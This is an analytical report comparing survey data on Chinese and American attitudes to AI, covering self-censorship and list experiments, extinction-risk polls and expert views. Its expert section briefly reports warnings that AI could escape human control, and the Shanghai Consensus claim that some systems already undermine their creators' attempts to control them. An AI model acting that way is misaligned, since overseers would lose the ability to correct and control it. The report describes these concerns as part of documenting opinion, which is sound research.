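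Both the health review and *Clusters of cultures* report that acquiescence is more common among older and less educated people. A poll that reached rural China might therefore find less real enthusiasm but more automatic agreement, and the two effects could partly cancel out.

Acquiescence cannot explain differences on questions that make people choose between two answers, because there is no statement to agree with. When Edelman asked whether people would gain from generative AI or be left behind, the share choosing "left behind" was 29 percentage points higher in the US than in China among the poorest quarter of respondents, and 26 points higher among the richest quarter. Edelman's online sample still has the same limits as the others.

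### Fear of answering frankly

Self-censorship means giving an answer that seems safe or expected instead of one's own view. According to China Leadership Monitor, researchers have surveyed political attitudes in China since the 1980s and still do, although research conditions have become more restrictive. When they ask directly, they often find that about 90% of people support the government. Researchers have long disagreed about whether to believe that figure, and their main tool for resolving the dispute is the list experiment.

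In a list experiment, researchers split respondents at random into two groups. The control group sees a few harmless statements, and each person reports only how many they agree with. The treatment group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one, and also reports only a number. Nobody reveals which statements they accept. Since chance alone decided who joined which group, the harmless statements should add equally to both averages, and any difference must come from the sensitive one:

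share who agree with the sensitive statement = average number in the treatment group − average number in the control group

Suppose the control group agrees with 1.6 of three statements on average, and the treatment group agrees with 2.3 of four. The difference is 0.7, so about 70% agree with the sensitive statement. If 90% agree when asked directly, direct questioning overstates agreement by about 20 points.

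The protection fails for anyone who agrees with all four statements, because the total then reveals the sensitive answer. Researchers try to prevent this by choosing harmless statements that few people would accept together. The method is also imprecise, because the harmless statements add random variation. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error would typically be around 8 percentage points.

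In *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, Robinson and Tannenberg (2018) ran four list experiments in an online survey in China, using common questions about support for the government. Direct questions overstated support on all four, by 16 to 22 points. In the version they published in 2019, the overstatement of confidence in the national government was higher, at 25 points. Hickel notes in *Support for government in China* that this still left 66% expressing confidence.

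For *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and about 2,000 others that November. They set quotas for age, gender, income and province, based on the 2010 census, to try to correct for respondents being younger, richer and more urban than the population. They asked about sensitive topics both directly and through a list, where respondents say how many statements apply to them but not which ones. Compared with the list results, direct questions overstated support for the Communist Party by an average of 25.5 or 28.5 points (the paper gives both figures). The list results also suggested that fear of repression kept nearly 40% from protesting, while only about 5% of all respondents gave that reason when asked directly in June.

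Carter and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper limit on support for the party. Support was highest for the statement that named Xi Jinping and lowest for the vaguest one, about China's system of government. This suggests that some respondents did not trust even the list to hide their views.

The subject of the question makes a large difference. In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) surveyed 1,602 Chinese internet users between April and June 2018, just after China removed its presidential term limit. They asked about the central government, local government and the term limit. The table compares their results with those of Carter and colleagues, in percentages.

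| Statement | Study | Asked directly | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust local government | Nicholson and Huang | 72.3 | 67.0 |
| Trust the central government | Nicholson and Huang | 90.4 | 76.7 |
| Support removing the term limit | Nicholson and Huang | 59.6 | 37.0 |
| Support Xi Jinping's leadership | Carter and colleagues | about 95 | 65–70 |
| Government works for the people | Carter and colleagues | 90–94 | about 65 |
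| China's system of government is best | Carter and colleagues | 85–89 | just over 50 |

The overstatement ranges from 5 points for local government to about 35 for the system of government. The 5-point figure is very uncertain because the margin of error around the 67% extends below 50%. The true overstatement could easily be zero or 15 points.

Other evidence points to less self-censorship. The political scientist Wenfang Tang ran a list experiment in a nationally representative face-to-face survey in 2012–13 and found that trust in the central government was overstated by only 4 points. Carter and colleagues object that other people could check some of the harmless statements on Tang's list, such as attending a sports match every week, so the list gave respondents less protection. The political climate had also changed by the time of the later studies.

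*In Search of Self-Censorship* (Shen and Truex, 2020) uses World Values Survey data from about 100 countries to compare how often people skip questions about the government with how often they skip harmless ones. In most authoritarian states, people did not skip political questions unusually often, which casts doubt on the idea that citizens there routinely fake support. But China had some of the largest gaps between the two rates, so the study gives less reason to trust stated support in China than in most other authoritarian states.

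Two findings support the reliability of the Chinese polls. Shen and Truex found that people born in the late 1980s and early 1990s skipped political questions at rates similar to those in Western democracies. They also cite an experiment by Xuchuan Lei and Jie Lu, in which Chinese respondents were no more likely to give politically correct answers when told that the Communist Party was connected with the survey. Neither finding rules out self-censorship. A young person who wants to be safe may give the approved answer instead of skipping the question, and Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among younger, wealthier and urban people, whom online polls about AI reach most easily.

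All these experiments asked about politics. An opinion about AI products carries much less risk than an opinion about Xi Jinping, and people in China express unwelcome views about AI. Chinese workers, for example, were about twice as likely as American workers to tell Ipsos that AI would probably replace their job. Respondents also reported growing worry about AI to the Academy, a state institution, which published the result. If people were as afraid to answer questions about AI as questions about the party, few should have reported such worries.

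AI is a national priority in China, so a respondent may feel that enthusiasm is the patriotic answer. Nicholson and Huang found that people who generally adjust their behaviour to impress others overstated their trust in the central government more than others did, which suggests that social norms matter as well as fear. Social norms could push answers the other way in the United States, where some people may play down their interest in AI because their friends dislike it.

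Self-censorship is therefore likely to be small for questions about products and larger for questions about the government's role. The finding that 77% of respondents in China are comfortable with their government's use of AI deserves much more suspicion than the finding that 83% are excited about AI products. If direct questions overstated excitement about AI products as much as they overstated trust in local government, the Chinese figure would fall from 83% to 78%. It would fall to 69% if the error were as large as the one for trust in the central government, and to about 58% if it matched the lower of the two averages from Carter and colleagues.

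### What "excited" and "trust" mean

Translation could lead people who feel the same to answer differently. English speakers use "excited" for anything from mild anticipation to agitation. A Chinese translator has to choose between words such as *xingfen*, which is close to "stirred up", and *qidai*, "looking forward to". More people would probably say they feel *qidai* than *xingfen* about a new phone or app.

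But the word "excited" can't explain much of the gap. The gap was 47 points when Ipsos asked whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, which doesn't mention an emotion. Excitement is also high in South Korea (74%) and Indonesia (76%), where Ipsos would have needed other translations of the word.

The word "trust" is a bigger problem. Edelman found that 87% of people in China trust AI, while Ipsos found that 79% don't always trust AI tools. Both can be true if people trust the technology overall but expect some of its answers to be wrong. Ipsos concludes from its figures that using AI does not mean trusting it. The Edelman result is therefore poor evidence that people in China believe AI systems' answers.

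Even when a translation has been carefully checked, it can be unclear why two groups score differently. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) tested a Chinese version of a questionnaire about how empathic a technology seems. Chinese participants gave markedly higher scores than English-speaking ones to technology that behaved without empathy, but not to technology that behaved with empathy. The researchers could not tell whether culture, recruitment or a Chinese reluctance to give very low ratings caused the difference.

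That kind of reluctance would affect average scores more than the Ipsos percentages. Someone who softens "strongly disagree" to "disagree" still counts as disagreeing.

### How much of the gap survives

The next table applies each correction separately to the Chinese figure for excitement and leaves the American figure at 33%. The corrections are illustrations, not estimates of the true values.

| Correction | China (%) | Gap with the US (points) |
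|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 50 |
| Sample speaks for 60% of adults, and 40% of the rest are excited | 66 | 33 |
| Sample speaks for 60% of adults, and none of the rest are excited | 50 | 17 |
| Acquiescence adds 13 points | 70 | 37 |
| Self-censorship as for local government | 78 | 45 |
| Self-censorship as for the central government | 69 | 36 |
| Self-censorship as for the Communist Party | 58 | 25 |

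No single correction removes the gap, but they could all apply at once. Subtracting 13 points for acquiescence and 5 for self-censorship from the 66% in the second row leaves 48%, which is still 15 points higher than in the United States. If we instead assume that 60% of the people outside the sample are excited, that acquiescence adds only 6 points and that nobody self-censors, the figure is 68% and the gap is 35 points.

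China would fall below the United States in excitement about AI products only if the harshest assumptions were both true, that nobody outside the sample is excited about these products and that people fear criticising an app as much as criticising the party. The forced-choice results, the World Risk Poll and the lower nervousness reported in China are all evidence against this.

Sampling deserves the most attention, because Ipsos acknowledges the problem and because it affects nervousness too. If the missing 40% of Chinese adults were as nervous as Americans, the nervous share in China would rise from 40% to about 50%, and the gap with the US would shrink from 24 points to 14. Correcting for acquiescence would instead widen the gap. The finding that people in China are more excited about AI than Americans is therefore safer than any estimate of how much less nervous they are.

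## What the public thinks of extreme risks from AI

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI could threaten human survival, but few mention the danger unless a pollster raises it. There is much less evidence from China. The main survey there covered students at two elite universities in April 2024, and only 17% of them agreed that AI could threaten the human race. But they supported government regulation of AI at least as strongly as American adults did.

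### A survey of elite Chinese students

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, polled 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. The students answered nine questions about AI between 18 and 20 April 2024. They were recruited through Treehole, a pair of online platforms, each open only to current students of its university. Each respondent received a random payment of 3 to 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80) through the messaging app WeChat, which also prevented anyone from answering twice with one account. About 60% of the respondents were men. The researchers think this matches the share of men at the two universities, though neither publishes the figure.

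Much of the wording came from American polls, especially an April 2023 poll by the think tank Rethink Priorities. Some terms had to change in translation. For example, "transformative AI" has no natural Chinese equivalent, so Corvino and Li used the Chinese for "frontier AI".

The students were very optimistic about AI, with 80% agreeing that it will do more good than harm for society and 7% disagreeing. Men (83%) were somewhat more likely to agree than women (76%). Yet 85% of the students also agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, and only 6% disagreed, so many held both views. Among Americans, however, Rethink Priorities found that people who expected more good than harm from AI were more likely to oppose regulating it.

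When the students ranked the risks of AI by how concerned they were about each, 27% put surveillance or loss of privacy first, more than chose any other risk. Existential risk received the second-most first-place rankings, but misinformation overtook it once the researchers counted the full rankings. On a separate question about the likeliest causes of human extinction, the students put misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals people did not intend) last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. These answers are compatible, because a student may think extinction is among the worst things AI could cause and still think nuclear war is more likely to cause it.

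Among respondents, 17% agreed that machines with AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. Half thought AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, and a third did not. Tsinghua students, who reported knowing more about AI, were less likely to expect this than students at Peking University.

Of the students surveyed, 61% rejected the statement that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 26% accepted it. A habit of agreeing with statements can't explain this result, because it would have made more students accept the statement. Self-censorship might explain it, since the Chinese government also favours cooperation. Corvino and Li identify this question and the one on regulation as the two with political implications, and note that students had to submit their WeChat IDs to get paid. However, the students' top concern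 was surveillance, which is not the safest answer in China, so fear probably did not shape the whole survey.

These results matter because many graduates of the two universities will go on to run Chinese companies and government departments. But Corvino and Li say the results don't represent China as a whole. The students were young and highly educated, lived in Beijing and volunteered on a student platform, so it is unclear whether the wider public would be more or less worried about extinction.

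An earlier survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation, provides a little evidence. In its all-Chinese sample, cited by Corvino and Li, 27% supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% supported a six-month pause in all research on large models. The combined 33% is close to the 35% of students who supported a worldwide six-month pause. In the Center's survey, 91% also wanted mandatory rules on ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in social services. Both groups strongly preferred regulating AI to stopping it.

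### American polls in 2023

The Rethink Priorities poll surveyed 2,444 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers adjusted the results to match the population in age, income, education, party and several other characteristics. The table compares these results with the students' answers, in percentages. Extinction has two rows because the pollster YouGov set no time limit, while Rethink Priorities asked about the next 50 years.

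| View | Chinese students, 2024 | US adults, 2023 | American poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80 | 48 | Rethink Priorities |
| Government should regulate AI | 85 | 70 | Rethink Priorities |
| Support a pause in developing large AI systems | 35 | 51 | Rethink Priorities |
| Oppose such a pause | 43 | 25 | Rethink Priorities |
| AI will become more intelligent than people | 50 | 67 | Rethink Priorities |
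| Worry about AI in daily life | 31 | 28 | Rethink Priorities |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17 | 44 | YouGov, in Rethink Priorities |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17 | 22 | Rethink Priorities |

The students and Americans differed most clearly in their optimism about AI's overall effect. The difference over extinction could be 27 points or 5, depending on the American poll, and neither comparison is exact because the students agreed or disagreed that AI could pose a threat, while the Americans judged how likely extinction was. The students worried about AI in daily life about as much as Americans did. The 15-point gap on regulation is also doubtful, because Rethink Priorities asked about a more specific idea, a federal agency like the one that approves medicines. In a November 2022 poll by Harris and MITRE, 82% of Americans supported government regulation in general.

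AI came last in the American ranking of threats, as it did among the Chinese students. Only 4% of Americans surveyed thought it the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. The Chinese students differ from the American samples in age and education as well as nationality, so students at elite American universities would be a fairer comparison.

### American polls since 2025

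Americans seem to fear AI more than they did in 2023. Android Central reported that Yahoo and YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults in October 2025. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control. YouGov's 2023 figure for extinction was 44%, though a small change in wording could account for some of the rise.

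The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against building superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults at about the same time. It found that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI unless it proves safe, and only 5% supported the current fast, unregulated development. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks the 64% down into 30% who wanted superhuman AI never to be developed and 34% who would accept it after confirmation that people can control it. The Future of Life Institute also reports that most respondents expected someone to build it anyway, and the largest group expected minimal safeguards, so many seem resigned. The sponsor's aims are a reason for caution about the exact numbers, particularly as few people outside the field had needed to form a view on superhuman AI before.

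In September 2026, several current and former AI company researchers warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and three polls followed within weeks. The latest, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

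More Americans worry about misuse of AI than about loss of control, even when the news is full of rogue AI. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order from a poll of 2,051 adults a week earlier.

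Despite their concern, only 30% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. But 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. A similar share of Chinese students surveyed (85%) wanted their government to regulate AI.

The third poll, by Public First for the news outlet POLITICO, also covered Europe. In the United States, 17% of 2,064 adults said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). POLITICO combined these groups to report that 63% say AI could destroy humanity one day, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The share who thought it almost certain was the same on the left and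 the right, but 58% on the left supported a pause in development, compared with 44% on the right. Overall support for a pause was 48%, slightly below the 51% in the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, so there is no sign that growing fear has made a pause more popular.

In each of Britain, Germany, France, Spain, Canada and the United States, between 55% and 65% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the poll. Support for a pause varied little, from 45% to 51%. On average, 12% thought the destruction of humanity was almost certain, which implies about 11% in the five countries other than the United States. Americans are therefore somewhat more likely to hold the most extreme view, but people in all six countries share the general fear, so American politics can't explain it.

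It is hard to tell how much the September warnings raised these figures, because nobody seems to have asked the same question about extinction just before and just after the warnings. Quinnipiac's question on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives gave nearly the same result as in March (53% said more harm), so the warnings did not worsen opinion of AI in general.

### Why the question changes the answer

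The next table puts the American results in order. All of them measure, in some sense, how many people take the danger seriously.

| Response | Poll | % |
|---|---|---|
| Pick AI from a list as the single likeliest cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 4 |
| Put AI among their top two political issues | The Argument, 2026 | 6 |
| Name AI, unprompted, among three likely causes of extinction | Existential Risk Observatory, in Rethink Priorities | 7 |
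| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 9 |
| The same within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 22 |
| Extinction from AI likely | The Argument, 2026 | 27 |
| Extinction from AI likely, with no time limit | YouGov, in Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 44 |
| AI likely to destroy humanity | Yahoo and YouGov, 2025 | 53 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | POLITICO, 2026 | 63 |
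| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | 73 |

Some of the spread reflects rising concern between 2023 and 2026, but most of it probably comes from differences in how the questions were asked. The figures are highest towards the bottom of the table, where the pollster raises the idea of AI wiping people out and respondents only have to react to it. With an open question, respondents have to think of AI themselves and name it over other dangers.

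The best comparison of open questions and lists comes from Britain. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and about 9% mentioned AI. The year before, YouGov had given Britons a list and let them choose up to three causes, and 17% chose AI. The open question produced higher figures than the list for climate change (58% against 38%) and pandemics (37% against 29%), partly because most people filled all three spaces, while those given the list chose only about two items. The extra answers should have raised the figure for AI too, but it was still only about half as high as with the list.

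Rethink Priorities suggests two reasons why people might pick AI from a list of possible causes of extinction but not name it unprompted. They may not think of AI until they see it on the list, or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. In a 2023 American poll, the think tank asked people to guess what percentage of others thought extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely, since people may describe others' views more frankly than their own. The median guess was 13%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. This slightly supports the second reason, but people could also have overestimated how worried others were.

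The word "concerned" raises the figures further. People may be concerned about something because they think it is probable, because it would be terrible, or because they often worry about it. In the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Around the same time, YouGov found that 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. YouGov then removed an earlier question that might have primed people to think badly of AI, and reworded the main question so that it no longer implied AI could end humanity. The result hardly changed, so a leading question was not the main cause of the high figure.

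How a survey describes AI itself can matter more. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI as computers that can think for themselves and found that only 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Two months later, Rethink Priorities did not use that description and found that 48% did, though it also offered more answers to choose from.

Even people who expect a catastrophe may not treat it as a political priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only about 2% of all voters both held that view and ranked AI among their top two issues. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's polling, argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), by the political consultancy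 Slingshot Strategies, is consistent with this. It collected spoken answers from 1,087 adults about how they felt about AI, and their most common worries were weak regulation, job loss and misinformation.

The low figures are a better guide to how much pressure a government faces now, and the high figures are a better guide to how people might react if something went badly wrong. The students' answers in the Chinese survey were all prompted, so if prompting has the same effect there as in Britain, fewer than 17% would have mentioned the danger unprompted.

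### Statements about the future in Germany and China

Most polls ask whether people fear an outcome, but not how they weigh it against AI's benefits. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 71 short statements about what AI might do within 10 years, from driving cars to destroying humanity. The 52 participants in Germany and 60 in China each judged a random 15 of these statements on how likely, how risky and how beneficial the outcome was, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

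Participants in China gave lower average ratings for risk than participants in Germany (4 against 18) and higher ones for benefit (22 against 7). Overall feeling differed more, at +20 in China and −12 in Germany. The two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought the statements were.

In both groups, people who saw more risk tended to see less benefit. The correlation was −0.50 in China and −0.34 in Germany, where it just missed statistical significance. The researchers also estimated how risk and benefit combined into the overall feeling about a statement. Leaving out a term that made no significant difference, and with all scores running from −1 to +1, their results are:

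Germany: overall feeling = −0.10 − 0.34 × risk + 0.72 × benefit

China: overall feeling = 0.10 − 0.46 × risk + 0.48 × benefit

German participants' feelings depended about twice as much on benefit as on risk, while Chinese participants gave the two nearly equal weight. The Chinese participants saw less risk, but a given amount of it counted against a statement slightly more than it did in Germany.

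The first number in each equation is how people feel about a statement they rate as neutral on both risk and benefit. It is 20 points higher in China than in Germany on a scale from −100 to +100, so the risks and benefits people reported leave much of the 32-point difference in overall feeling unexplained. Brauner and colleagues suggest trust in government as one possible cause. A general habit of giving favourable ratings would have the same effect.

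Participants in Germany rated the risk of AI that humans can no longer control at 70, compared with 7 in China. But on average only about 13 people in China and 11 in Germany rated each statement, so two or three people could change a result a lot. Participants in Germany even rated the destruction of humanity as a low risk (−21), although the researchers had asked them to judge the risk if it came true. The rating in China was 14. Both groups thought this outcome unlikely, but participants in Germany thought it even less likely than those in China did.

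The averages across all 71 statements are more reliable, but they come from only 112 people, whom the researchers found through their own networks. A Chinese graduate student passed the questionnaire to friends, colleagues and family. Both groups were young and well educated, and 41 of the 60 participants in China were women, compared with 21 of the 52 in Germany. The study suggests that people in the two countries may weigh risks differently, but it can't show what Germans or Chinese people in general think.

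### No recent Chinese poll on loss of control

There appears to be no public poll from China since April 2024 with a question about loss of control or AGI. The nearest is a July 2026 poll by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), in which 85% said the rapid development of AI creates new challenges for global security and governance. But CGTN polled internet users around the world, not a sample of people in China, and someone could agree with that statement while thinking only of deepfakes.

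Quinnipiac's 73% is not directly comparable with the 17% of Chinese students. The first figure measures American adults' concern about a possible threat in 2026, while the second measures elite students' agreement in 2024 that the threat exists. AI agents have become far more capable since 2024 and have caused serious incidents, so the students might answer differently today.

Journalists report that people in China remain fairly calm. Many see warnings of an AI doomsday as remote and Western, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). *Защо Китай не се притеснява от AI апокалипсис?*, a Bulgarian account of a CNN report from September 2026, quotes a 22-year-old business student in Beijing who believes the government can fully manage the risks. Interviews like these agree with the student survey, but they can't show how common such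 views are, and people who give their names to a foreign reporter have more reason to be careful than people who fill in a questionnaire.

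## What experts in each country think

American AI experts are far more hopeful than the American public about AI's effects on jobs, the economy and medicine, but they also think a major AI disaster is more likely than the public does. Nobody appears to have asked Chinese experts and the Chinese public the same questions. The Chinese evidence consists of a small ranking exercise, reports from state-affiliated institutes and warnings by individual scientists. It shows what some influential people fear, but not how many experts agree with them.

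### A ranking by Chinese policy advisers

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has twice asked members of China's AI policy community to rank a list of risks by how much each concerns them over the coming decade. About 12 people took part, all of whom inform government regulation or company policy. They ranked AI's impact on jobs sixth out of seven in early 2024 and second in early 2026, when it was almost tied with misinformation and far ahead of the other risks, as Sheehan reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*.

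Catastrophic risk was also on the list, as were bias and discrimination. Sheehan gives no exact rank for either, but both came far behind jobs and misinformation in 2026. Without the 2024 positions, it is unclear whether catastrophic risk has moved up or down. A ranking is also relative, so the participants could have become more afraid of a catastrophe and still ranked it low because their fears about jobs grew faster.

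Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific and closer to a focus group than a survey. He warns that the participants are a selected group and that their rankings may not reflect deeply held beliefs. He also doesn't say whether the same people took part both times. With 12 people, one participant who moves a risk from last place to first changes its average rank by half a place. Still, more than one or two people would have to change their rankings to raise job losses by four places. Several people in the policy community also told him independently that a 2024 dispute over driverless taxis in Wuhan had made officials take job losses seriously.

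Chinese standards documents changed in the same direction. A leading standards body published an AI safety framework in 2024 and a second version in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treat the second version as a statement of how the country's technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. The first version said only that AI was changing traditional views of employment, while the second predicted a "significant decline in demand for traditional labor". But it also showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Chinese experts seem to have become more worried about several risks at once, which a ranking of those risks would not show.

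### Chinese judgements on loss of control

The most systematic Chinese judgement comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that helps to set standards and tests AI models. In a 58-page report published in November 2025, CAICT suggested ranking risks by the severity and likelihood of the harm and the maturity of the technology. The table shows how CAICT applied these criteria, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

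| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harms that current systems already cause (no examples given) | High | High | – | High |
| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| AGI that becomes self-aware or escapes control | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium-low |
| Uses of AI still at the proof-of-concept stage | – | – | – | Low |

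A chatbot that leaks data therefore gets a higher priority than AGI that escapes human control, although the harm would be far smaller. CAICT rates loss of control low because it thinks the danger is not close, but it still calls for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Someone who expects AGI within a few years could use the same scheme and put loss of control near the top. The rating also reflects the AI of late 2025, so CAICT might rate the risk differently now.

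CAICT's testing fits these priorities. Alongside the report, it published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. It rated two of them high-risk and nine medium-risk, and non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which Concordia AI finds surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly warned about that kind of misuse. The report also notes that foreign safety tests tend to look for frontier risks and malicious intentions in models, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with China's laws, policies and values.

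Some senior figures sound more alarmed than CAICT. The scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, in April 2025. Three months later, he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that once AI runs its own training, it could go beyond what people can predict and control. But only one slide of his talk dealt with safety and governance, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

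Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank, named two global dangers in an interview later that year, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. One was losing control of advanced, self-learning systems. The other was that great powers, uncertain about new technology, would misjudge each other and slide into confrontation. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has given the strongest warning. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), he told the United Nations Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term.

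Lawyers have begun to discuss what powers the state should have to deal with such dangers. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the drafting of one of two unofficial model AI laws, wants the State Council to be able to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars don't agree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. He also co-wrote an article in *Science* with other legal experts and staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek. It recommended more caution with frontier models because misuse of open-source models could create "extreme risks".

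These statements matter because scientists and other intellectuals can influence Chinese policy. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay about three prominent researchers, argues that not all policy comes from Xi Jinping and that such people's comments give clues to what may happen. But the statements can't show how common a view is. Concordia AI and MIRI both look for evidence that China takes AI safety seriously, so a scientist who thinks the danger is exaggerated is less likely to appear in their publications. Official interest is uneven. At the World Internet Conference in November 2025, an expert report warned of risks to human survival, but the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI.

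### Statements signed by Chinese and foreign scientists

Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading computer scientists and policy experts from China and the West. The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai in July 2025, produced the "Shanghai Consensus". Its signatories warn that future systems may deceive people and escape human control. They want developers to give assurances that frontier models are safe, countries to agree on verifiable red lines, and researchers to do more work on AI that is safe by design.

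The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University; and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI company Stepfun. The foreign signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the American Center for AI Safety. Earlier statements in the series mostly described the danger as a future one. According to Concordia AI, whose chief executive also signed, the Shanghai statement adds that some systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

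The report at the 2025 World Internet Conference was also a joint effort, led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, with contributions from about 40 Chinese and foreign experts. It proposed emergency procedures for countries to suspend risky experiments and stop deploying models. China's internet regulator organises the conference, so the report may reach officials more directly than the Shanghai Consensus.

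Joint statements are good evidence that fear of losing control of AI is not limited to the West, but they show little about what typical experts in either country think, because people who disagree with a statement don't sign it.

### American experts and the American public

In the United States, researchers have asked experts and the public the same questions. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts lived in the United States, had written for or presented at AI conferences in 2023 or 2024, and said their work related to AI. The table gives the percentages who expected AI to have a positive impact over the next 20 years, as Stanford HAI reports them.

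| Subject | Experts | Public | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 73 | 23 | 50 |
| The economy | 69 | 21 | 48 |
| Medical care | 84 | 44 | 40 |
| School education | 61 | 24 | 37 |
| Personal relationships | 22 | 7 | 15 |
| Elections | 11 | 9 | 2 |

Experts were almost as pessimistic as the public about AI's effect on elections. They were also less optimistic about the number of jobs than about how people will do them. Over 20 years, 19% of experts expected AI to lead to more jobs and 39% expected fewer, compared with 5% and 64% of the public. Experts were more pessimistic than the public about some occupations. For example, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

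On Pew's general question, 51% of the public and 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to the technology news site eWeek. But both groups worried that regulation would not go far enough. The experts had built careers in AI, which may have made them hopeful about it or given them a reason to sound hopeful. The survey is also more than two years old, which is a long time in this field.

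The best newer source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, has surveyed roughly every month since June 2025. Its members forecast specific events, and the institute rewards accuracy on some questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to about 1,400 members of the American public and to 60 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

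The experts in the first survey were mostly American, with about two-thirds living in North America. Only 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on the recruitment lists (7%) took part, and the rest of the panel joined by other routes. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about extreme risks from AI, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents' answers less weight to correct for this, the overall results hardly changed.

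Experts on the panel were also more optimistic than the public. In spring 2026, 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This gap of about 16 points is much smaller than the gaps Pew found on jobs and the economy, perhaps because the question was broader and the panel includes many economists and policy specialists. Similar shares of experts (68.4%) and the public (66.7%) expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

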